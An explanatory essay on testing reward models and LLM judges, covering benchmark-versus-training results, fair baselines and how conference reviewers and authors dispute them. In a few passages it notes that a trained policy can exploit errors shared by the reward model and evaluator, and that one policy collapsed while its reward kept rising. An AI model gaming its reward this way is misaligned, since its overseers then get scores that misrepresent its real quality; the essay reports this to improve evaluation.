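Frick and colleagues checked their PPE benchmark against human votes in September 2024. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the top-scoring answer became the chosen one and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without sampling new answers during training. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between the nine trained models and three unaltered models.

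The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the site's Elo-like scale, against 1178 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before the extra training. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored 2 to 6 points below the original Llama. Those deficits are within the noise, so four popular reward models produced no detectable improvement. The policy trained with the largest of them, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, came last. A downstream test should therefore include the original policy, because otherwise a reward model could look successful for beating Nemotron without improving the policy.

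PPE's scores correlated at 0.77 with the human results, and accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. RewardBench scores correlated negatively, though Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation to explain. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for PPE's correlation is roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation may also be too high, because the researchers compared many metrics and because the benchmark's human votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from the same website. They also caution that the results apply to one policy and to DPO, and that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

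### RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N better than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. For best-of-N, the first-stage Tulu 3 8B model generated 16 answers to each question from seven tests, and each of 113 reward models selected one answer per question. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger models were right so often that selecting among their answers made less difference. The correlation might therefore not hold for a stronger model.

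They then used PPO to train the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. Its average score over nine tests was 54.1 before training. These are five of the runs:

| Reward model's backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
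| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based one has the highest benchmark score and the highest best-of-16 result, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The reward model in the second row scores 23 points lower on the benchmark and improved the policy by 6.1 points. Using only Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO run, also reduced the gain.

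A low benchmark score is still a useful warning that a reward model is bad, but in Malik and colleagues' experiments the benchmark couldn't rank the good ones. They deliberately trained three reward models on flipped labels, and the resulting policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. Nine other reward models, which matched the policy in both backbone and prompts, scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

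The choice of reward models can reverse the correlation between benchmark scores and results after training. Across all 17 runs, the published RewardBench 2 and PPO scores have a correlation of 0.72. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72. The researchers picked the 17 to cover different conditions, so neither figure is a general estimate of the benchmark's value.

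Malik and colleagues attribute the Llama-based models' poor results to a mismatch in lineage between the reward model and the policy. The two backbones differ only in their post-training, so they are more closely related than this suggests. The drop in performance could be larger with reward models from an unrelated family such as Qwen, but the researchers didn't run PPO with any because models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to combine. The gap persisted when they loosened the penalty on moving away from the starting policy. The Llama-based models also scored well on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, so the problem isn't specific to one benchmark.

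Frick and colleagues' results suggest that using a reward model from the same family as the policy is neither sufficient nor always necessary to improve the policy. Skywork's 2024 reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B came from the same family as their policy but didn't improve it, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy of the nine. A mismatch may matter less with DPO because the reward model only has to score answers from the original policy.

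### Rebuilding the rival for the policy in use

The reward models in the first and fourth rows of the table have the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs, and differ only in their backbones. If a paper presented the first as its new method and downloaded the fourth as a baseline, it would report a 5.9-point gain after PPO, even though the two methods are identical.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to adopt the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the trained model itself. The same applies to baselines. Researchers who claim that their method trains better policies should retrain the rival method from a backbone that suits the policy, with the same preference data. The rival's published benchmark score isn't enough, because it may come from a backbone that does poorly with this policy.

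This is impossible when the rival's data are private, as with Skywork-Reward-V2. Researchers could then run the test on two policies, one related to each reward model, so that each reward model has the advantage once. If one reward model led on both policies, its lead would be hard to explain by lineage.

A paper that claims to offer the best available reward model should still use the released competing model as a baseline, despite the mismatch. It should then report which policies it tested, because the ranking may change with other policies.

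### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Best-of-N selection involves no training, so the policy can't drift, but a judge with respectable scores can still fail at it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much GPT-5's choices improved on random ones:

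recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks),

where each term is the average reference score. Recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation is between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Such differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings and 81% in the reference scores. Recognising an easy prompt raises the correlation but doesn't help to choose between answers to it. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was just 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Ties for first place had to be broken at random.

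Direct comparison worked better than rating each answer when there were only two answers. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. This advantage doesn't always hold with four answers. In a stricter test that counted tokens, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer, although the GPT-5 part of that test was only a pilot.

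Easy answers can also make a judge seem better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, even though the judge had not changed. A comparison of two judges is therefore fair only if both evaluate the same answers, and those answers should be as close to each other in quality as the ones the judges will evaluate in use.

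Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project and acknowledges that they are only a proxy for true quality, so the exact recovery rates are uncertain. The result is compatible with the 0.87 correlation for RewardBench 2. That benchmark compares answers to the same prompt, so recognising an easy prompt does not raise a reward model's score.

### What a fair downstream test controls

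Every run should start from the same policy and use the same prompts for the same number of steps. Each reward model needs several random seeds and its own hyperparameters, tuned with equal effort. For example, PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy. The same penalty restrains the policy much more if rewards range from −1 to 1 than if they range from −10 to 10.

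Papers should report both the peak and the final result. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings, which is reasonable for a developer who can tell when to stop training. But reporting only the best checkpoint would hide a collapse like the one under RRM-32B, which can't be detected from the reward because the reward keeps rising. As with prompts, researchers should choose the best checkpoint on validation data and report its score on separate test data.

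The evaluator should be independent of the reward. If the reward model, its teacher or a closely related model rates the final answers, the policy can score well by exploiting errors common to the reward and the evaluator. Even human raters aren't fully independent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is usually both the training signal and the test, so failures in the two tend to coincide. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers. For open-ended conversation, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends human judgements held out from training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

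### When a full test costs too much

A reasonable objection is that most laboratories can't afford all this. Trying five settings for each of two reward models, then repeating each model's best setting with three new seeds, takes 16 training runs, and collecting human votes costs extra. Frick and colleagues limited their experiment to nine reward models because of the cost. The results are also hard to interpret because a bad policy may be due to the reinforcement learning rather than the reward model, whereas a benchmark tests the reward model alone.

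Best-of-N is the most practical substitute for training. Researchers can generate the answers once and reuse them for every reward model, as Malik and colleagues did for 113 models. It directly tests claims about selecting answers but is weaker evidence about training. The Llama-based reward model that was best at selecting answers was among the worst of the properly trained ones when used for PPO.

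Better metrics can make a benchmark more predictive of results after training. Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average reward. It requires sampling answers from the policy but no training. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations were still below 0.4. Wen and colleagues found that ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. With a fixed labelling budget, however, the extra answers had no clear benefit for PPO.

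Researchers can also report a reward model's scores in its weakest categories. In the PPE experiment, these scores predicted the human results better than averages did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. Gehrmann likewise suggests designing leaderboards to find shortcomings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark about individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

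For generative reward models, Lai and colleagues suggest counting a verdict as correct only if its reasoning also matches a reference explanation. This measure correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But the calculation seems to cover only seven reward models. One of them, RRM-32B, had the lowest score and its policy collapsed, so it could account for much of the correlation. With seven models, even the 0.38 has a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9.

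None of these substitutes is reliable enough to support a claim about training without at least one training run. A laboratory with the budget for only two runs should use them for the proposed method and its closest matched baseline, and compare the remaining baselines by best-of-N on the same policy's answers. Two runs can't rule out luck, but they could still reveal a collapse that the benchmark scores didn't show. A laboratory with no budget for training runs can still publish its benchmark and best-of-N results, as long as it doesn't claim that its reward model trains better policies.

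## How reviewers and authors disagree

Peer reviewers decide whether a paper can omit a training run or a comparison with a particular rival. Many papers on reward models go to conferences that publish their instructions to reviewers. The three most relevant sets of instructions come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), and ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for the main language-processing conferences.

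### The written rules

ACL Rolling Review has the most detailed rules. It gives a code to each common flaw in papers and each common mistake in reviews, so that both sides can cite them in an argument. Six of the codes bear directly on baselines:

| Code | Found in | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Papers | Baselines without enough tuning for a fair comparison, prompt tuning included, or the best results from an unknown number of trials |
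| M4 | Papers | A choice of models and benchmarks with no clear link to the claims |
| H5 | Reviews | Faulting a paper for not beating the state of the art when it doesn't claim to |
| H13 | Reviews | Treating an extra experiment as a reason to reject when the claim doesn't depend on it |
| H14 | Reviews | Asking for a comparison with a closed model that doesn't bear directly on the claim |
| H15 | Reviews | Preferring another approach when the authors' own approach can answer a worthwhile question without misleading anyone |

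An author who tries 20 prompts for the new method and one for the judge, then reports only the best scores, breaks both halves of R1. ACL Rolling Review also asks reviewers to name the missing methods, not just write that recent baselines are missing. If a review ignores H13 or H14, authors can report it to the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

ICLR's 2026 guide leaves more to judgement. Reviewers may ask for new experiments, but these should be "limited in scope" and test the paper's existing results rather than significantly change its content. Falling short of the state of the art is not by itself a reason to reject a paper.

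ICLR also reprints two reviews from earlier conferences as good examples, and these go further than its rules. One recommends rejecting a paper on a new reinforcement learning algorithm. The reviewer suspects that DQN, a standard rival, lost on two small control tasks only because the authors had not tuned it for them. DQN's default settings suit Atari games, and DQN won on the one Atari game in the paper. In another experiment, the authors gave every method the same learning rate. The reviewer calls this "not a valid comparison", because the new method may work better at that value. The same objection could be made to using one prompt for both a trained reward model and an untrained judge.

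The other example is mostly favourable, but its reviewer notes that one of the paper's improvements requires extra computation and asks how long the method takes compared with its rivals. The same question applies to *Reward Reasoning Models*, which reports better benchmark results for models that use extra computation before they judge.

NeurIPS (2026) requires reviewers who suggest an experiment to explain what question it would answer. Reviewers should remember that authors may not have the computing power to run it quickly. Before the authors reply, area chairs write a first summary that separates core problems from "unreasonable requests for additional experiments". The handbook's examples of core problems are an incorrect proof and a missing critical baseline. An area chair who gets good answers to every question on the list should be ready to accept the paper.

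Which comparisons are critical depends partly on the kind of paper. NeurIPS asks whether a general paper handles a difficult task better than previous work. A theory paper needs no experiments. An applied paper should compare its methods with the ones people already use for the task, including those from outside machine learning. Gehrmann similarly criticizes reward-model papers that ignore translation metrics.

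None of the three conferences defines how much tuning is enough, which experiments are limited in scope, or which baselines are critical, so reviewers and authors have to argue these points case by case.

### When a rival is too new or too unofficial

The conferences differ most over which competing work authors may leave out of their comparisons. ACL Rolling Review requires comparisons only with closely related work published at least three months before the submission deadline. ICLR's limit is two months, and it never requires comparison with work that exists only as a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review). NeurIPS uses a fixed cutoff date, 1 March 2026, for both preprints and published papers.

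| Missing rival | ACL Rolling Review | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a year before the deadline | Reviewers can object | Reviewers can object | Reviewers can object |
| Preprint only, a year old | Usually just a suggestion | Not a reason to reject | Reviewers can object |
| Published ten weeks before the deadline | Not required | Reviewers can object | Depends on whether it was online by 1 March |
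| Preprint only, two weeks old | Not required | Not a reason to reject | Not a reason to reject, but authors should compare if feasible |

The second row matters most for reward models, because developers often release a model long before any paper about it passes peer review. RightDiff left out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models 16 months after their release. If the Skywork paper had still been a preprint, a reviewer under ICLR's 2026 rules could not have rejected RightDiff for that omission, but a NeurIPS reviewer could have. ICLR's reason is that authors may not know about unpublished work, which wouldn't apply here because RightDiff cites the Skywork paper.

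The case for ICLR's rule is that nobody has vetted a preprint's results, and authors can't keep up with everything posted online. That is a good reason not to copy a preprint's scores, but a weaker reason to ignore a model whose weights are public, since anyone can test it. So the NeurIPS rule seems better for reward models.

Under ACL Rolling Review's rules, the three months still count from the original deadline when a paper is resubmitted, and returning reviewers should not raise new problems unless the revision created them. Otherwise, each round would bring new demands and authors might never finish. But the best reward models can improve a lot in the meantime, so a paper on its second or third submission can follow the rules and still use baselines that few developers would choose any more.

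These exemptions limit what reviewers can hold against a paper, but they don't make its claims true. An author may leave out a competing reward model released a month earlier, but if that model scores higher, the abstract is still wrong to call the author's model the best.

### "You only beat your own backbone"

This dispute and the next three are arguments that reviewers and authors could make under the rules, not exchanges from actual reviews. Each depends on whether the paper claims to offer the best available model, a better method, or training that is worth the resources it uses.

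Suppose a paper reports that Qwen3-8B trained as a judge beats the same model without that training. A reviewer can object that almost any competent training would achieve this, and that even training the model only to produce readable verdicts might be enough. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the paper's method to an ordinary one.

The author can reply that the backbone is the only baseline with the same starting weights, so it gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of training. The author can also cite H5 if the paper never claimed state-of-the-art results.

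If the paper claims only that a model of this size can learn to judge from, say, a cheap source of labels, the author is right that the backbone with a well-tuned prompt is a sufficient baseline. If it claims a better method, the reviewer is right, but the author needs to add only one model, trained in the usual way from the same backbone on the same data. *Generative Verifiers*, for example, proposes training verifiers (reward models that check solutions) to write text instead of training them as classifiers, so the most important comparison is with a classifier trained from the same backbone on the same data.

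A reviewer who asks for that one model can easily explain what the comparison would show, as NeurIPS requires. A reviewer who asks for ten leaderboard models from an author who doesn't claim to have the best model is making the mistake described in H13. If the author does claim to have the best available model, comparisons with the strongest competing models are essential, and the backbone hardly matters.

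### "Your judge prompt is weak"

Here the reviewer can point to R1, which mentions prompt tuning. The complaint is most convincing when authors spent months on their own method but took the judge's prompt from an old benchmark. A better prompt takes little work to test, and in the re-test of SAMRE, a simple prompt roughly matched the proposed method.

Authors can fairly object that they can never satisfy a request to "tune it more." ACL Rolling Review's demand for specific criticism helps here. A reviewer who finds a prompt weak should name the defect, such as a missing request for reasoning, or supply a better version, so that the author has something definite to test.

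Authors are less convincing when they reply that the prompt comes from a well-known paper. Another ACL Rolling Review code, G2, lets reviewers challenge a bad precedent, and REIFE showed that a popular prompt can be weak.

A reviewer who objects that the prompted judge had a weak prompt should prevail if the paper claims that training is worth its cost, because a developer could try a better prompt before paying for any training. If the paper claims that one training method beats another, the prompted judge is only a reference point, so a weak prompt is worth fixing but is a poor reason to reject the paper.

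The trained model may also depend on its prompt. *J1* (Whitehouse et al., 2026) reports that its method for training judges is effective across different seed prompts. Testing several prompts helps rule out a gain that comes from one lucky wording. Scoring the untrained judge under each prompt would also answer the reviewer's complaint, because the best of those scores is a tuned baseline.

### "Your rivals use other data"

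Skywork's experiment with 39 public datasets showed that training data alone can change a reward model's average score by many points. A reviewer can therefore argue that a three-point lead over a model trained on different data is no evidence for a new method.

Reviewers have not always objected to differences in data and model size. In 2020, the NeurIPS meta-review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an early paper on training a language model with a reward model, listed strong results "with large data scale and model size" among the paper's merits. It criticized the paper for having little technical novelty. A reviewer today might ask how much of the gain came from scale.

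Authors have several good replies. Readers can use only released models, so a table without them would be less helpful. Outsiders can't retrain a rival whose data are private, and retraining five rivals would be more than a limited request. The difference in data may also put the new model at a disadvantage, since a rival may have trained on benchmark questions. Zhilin Wang's test of Skywork's flagship did not rule this out for that model.

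A reviewer who objects that the reward models were trained on different data is right if the author claims a better method. The author should then retrain at least the closest competing model on the same data. The objection doesn't hold if the claim is about which model to use or about the dataset itself.

An author who can't do the retraining can narrow the claim from "our method beats theirs" to "our model beats the version they released", which the existing table supports. This is easy at ICLR because authors can revise their papers during the discussion. At NeurIPS they can't revise until the paper is accepted, so reviewers have to trust a promise to change the wording. The final abstract also can't differ substantially from the submitted one.

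### "You left out the newest model"

H14 gives authors good grounds to decline requests for comparisons with closed models. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data, so a high score may reflect contamination. However quickly the authors work, a newer model will appear before the paper does. If the paper is about a method, beating the newest model proves little, for the same reason that beating GPT-4o proves little.

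But authors lose this protection when they themselves claim to beat closed models. *RM-R1* reports in its abstract that its models outperform much larger open models and proprietary ones, such as GPT-4o, by up to 4.9%. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a comparison with a more recent closed model than GPT-4o, because it would bear directly on that claim. Readers will probably take "proprietary models" to mean the ones they use today.

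Authors can largely avoid the dispute by naming and dating the model they compare against. A claim like "more accurate than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o" stays true whatever comes out next. Authors who claim to be "better than leading proprietary judges" need to test a leading judge from around the submission date. A reviewer who asks for that test is usually being reasonable, since it requires no training.

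### How often reviewers get the facts wrong

Some of these disputes rest on a misreading. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, had 15 graduate students check 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. A question counted as misinformed if the paper already answered it, and a stated weakness did if it was incorrect or rested on an incorrect premise about the paper. By these definitions, 26.4% of the questions and 15.2% of the weaknesses were misinformed.

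The sample contained 143 questions and 514 weaknesses, so the standard errors are about 3.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The true errors are probably larger because many of these comments concern the same papers. Submissions have also grown since then, from about 7,400 at ICLR 2024 to over 19,000 at ICLR 2026, and the pressure on reviewers may have changed the rates.

These figures are little comfort to authors, since roughly 85% of the weaknesses were not misinformed. The figures also measure factual errors, not unreasonable demands. "The paper does not compare with model X" can be true and still break H14, so the share of unreasonable baseline requests could be well above or below 15%.

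The most useful part of *ReviewScore* for an argument about baselines may be its method. Ryu and colleagues had a language model break each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and the students then judged the premises separately. Take the complaint "The gain is unconvincing because the judge's prompt was not tuned." It has at least three premises:

1. The authors did not tune the judge's prompt.
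2. Tuning would have closed most of the gap.
3. A gap that tuning would mostly close is weak evidence that training was worth its cost.

Reviewers and authors usually disagree about the second premise, which is an unstated prediction. Anyone can check the first by reading the paper, and the third is hard to deny. The stricter of the two scoring rules in *ReviewScore* counts an argument as misinformed if even one premise is false. An author with a large lead can therefore admit to using an untuned prompt and still rebut the objection by testing a handful of other prompts and showing that none brings the baseline close.

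Ryu and colleagues also tested whether language models could find misinformed points. Eight leading models agreed only moderately with the human annotators, with kappa values of 0.3 to 0.4. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### What rebuttals change

After reviews come out, authors can reply in a rebuttal, and reviewers can change their scores. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared about 73,000 scores from before and after this stage in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*.

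| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Scores raised | 17% | 23% |
| Scores lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Scores raised, among reviews the authors answered | 22% | 30% |
| Reviews whose reviewer joined the discussion | 40% | 51% |

The fourth row, derived from the paper's participation rates, matters more to an author deciding whether to reply. The last row is discouraging for anyone considering an expensive new experiment. In about half of the 2025 cases, the reviewer wrote nothing in the discussion.

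A small change in score can still decide whether a paper is accepted. The most common increase was from 5 to 6, close to the borderline for acceptance. In 2025, 56% of papers whose average score rose were accepted, compared with 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Not all of that difference is due to the replies, because the papers whose scores rose also started higher, at 5.2 on average compared with 4.3.

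Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers. Insufficient or weak baselines were among the most common complaints about experiments. Criticism of a paper's experiments was the second-strongest predictor of its initial score, after criticism of its novelty.

Kargaran and colleagues found that replies that backed up a clarification with evidence tended to go with higher scores, while vague defences tended to go with unchanged ones. But agreeing or disagreeing without evidence was associated with higher scores almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.19, against 0.23 for evidence). People who write better papers may just have more evidence to offer and less to argue about. Kargaran and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and the results concern rebuttals in general rather than replies that add a baseline, so they don't show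 that authors should run a missing baseline.

Reviewers also influence one another. Apart from a reviewer's own initial score, the best predictor of a score change was the other reviewers' average score. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9% to 10% over the period. In 2025, about 470 scores rose even though the authors had not replied to the review, and many changes came within an hour of the reviews' release. An author whose score rises after adding a baseline therefore can't be sure that the baseline was the reason.

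The timing of a reply seems to matter less than the summary of Kargaran and colleagues' paper suggests. They report that authors did best when they first replied in the middle of the 2025 rebuttal period, when nearly a third of first replies preceded a higher score, only slightly above the 30% for all answered reviews. Very early and very late replies did worse, perhaps because some were rushed.

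### Who pays for a missing baseline

Authors choose the baselines, and a weak one makes their own gain look larger, whether or not they mean to mislead anyone.

Reviewers have the opposite problem because they can ask for a retrained rival in one sentence, while the retraining may take days on many GPUs. Reviewers are also anonymous and can give the paper a low score whatever the result. ACL Rolling Review has added some accountability by letting authors report poor reviews. Since May 2025, a reviewer whose conduct is "highly irresponsible" may also lose the right to submit papers in the next cycle. But that penalty is for extreme cases, such as rude, very short or AI-generated reviews, so a polite request for many unnecessary baselines is unlikely to qualify.

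The review schedule encourages hurried experiments. The ICLR 2026 discussion period lasted 22 days, from 11 November to 3 December. DeepSeek-GRM took about 35 hours to train. With the same hardware, an author could retrain one baseline of similar size during the discussion period, but trying 20 settings one after another would take 29 days. A baseline that first appears in a rebuttal will therefore often have had only one or two attempts, while the proposed method has had months of work.

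Authors also have a reason to stop running experiments as soon as the result is favourable. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores differ only by chance from run to run. An author runs each method once and, if the new method loses, runs it again and keeps the better of its two scores. The rival then comes out ahead only if its single run beats both of the new method's, which happens a third of the time. The author can therefore report a lead in two-thirds of cases instead of half.

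Critics who rerun baselines are under similar pressure and also make mistakes, such as the missing question in the SAMRE re-test. A baseline added in a hurry deserves the same scrutiny as one included from the start, whichever side it favours.

NeurIPS discourages rushed baselines by telling reviewers and area chairs to base their recommendation on the original submission. Authors may report new results in a reply of up to 10,000 characters per review, but they can't upload a revised paper. But a critical baseline missing from the submission may then get little weight, even if the authors run it properly. ICLR lets authors add the new baseline directly to the paper, which helps readers but gives authors more reason to rush.

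An author can test 20 prompts during a three-week rebuttal, so a reviewer can fairly ask for a tuned prompt when the baseline is a prompted judge. Retraining a rival reward model is much harder to fit into that time. If the claim depends on a retrained rival, the reviewer would do better to ask for a narrower claim or recommend resubmission than to demand the training run.

Reviewers can also say in advance what would raise or lower their score, as NeurIPS strongly encourages them to do. A reviewer might write, "I will raise my score if the method still leads by two points after you try 20 varied prompts on the untrained judge." The author then knows whether the experiment is worth running, and the reviewer can't easily ask for another one afterward.
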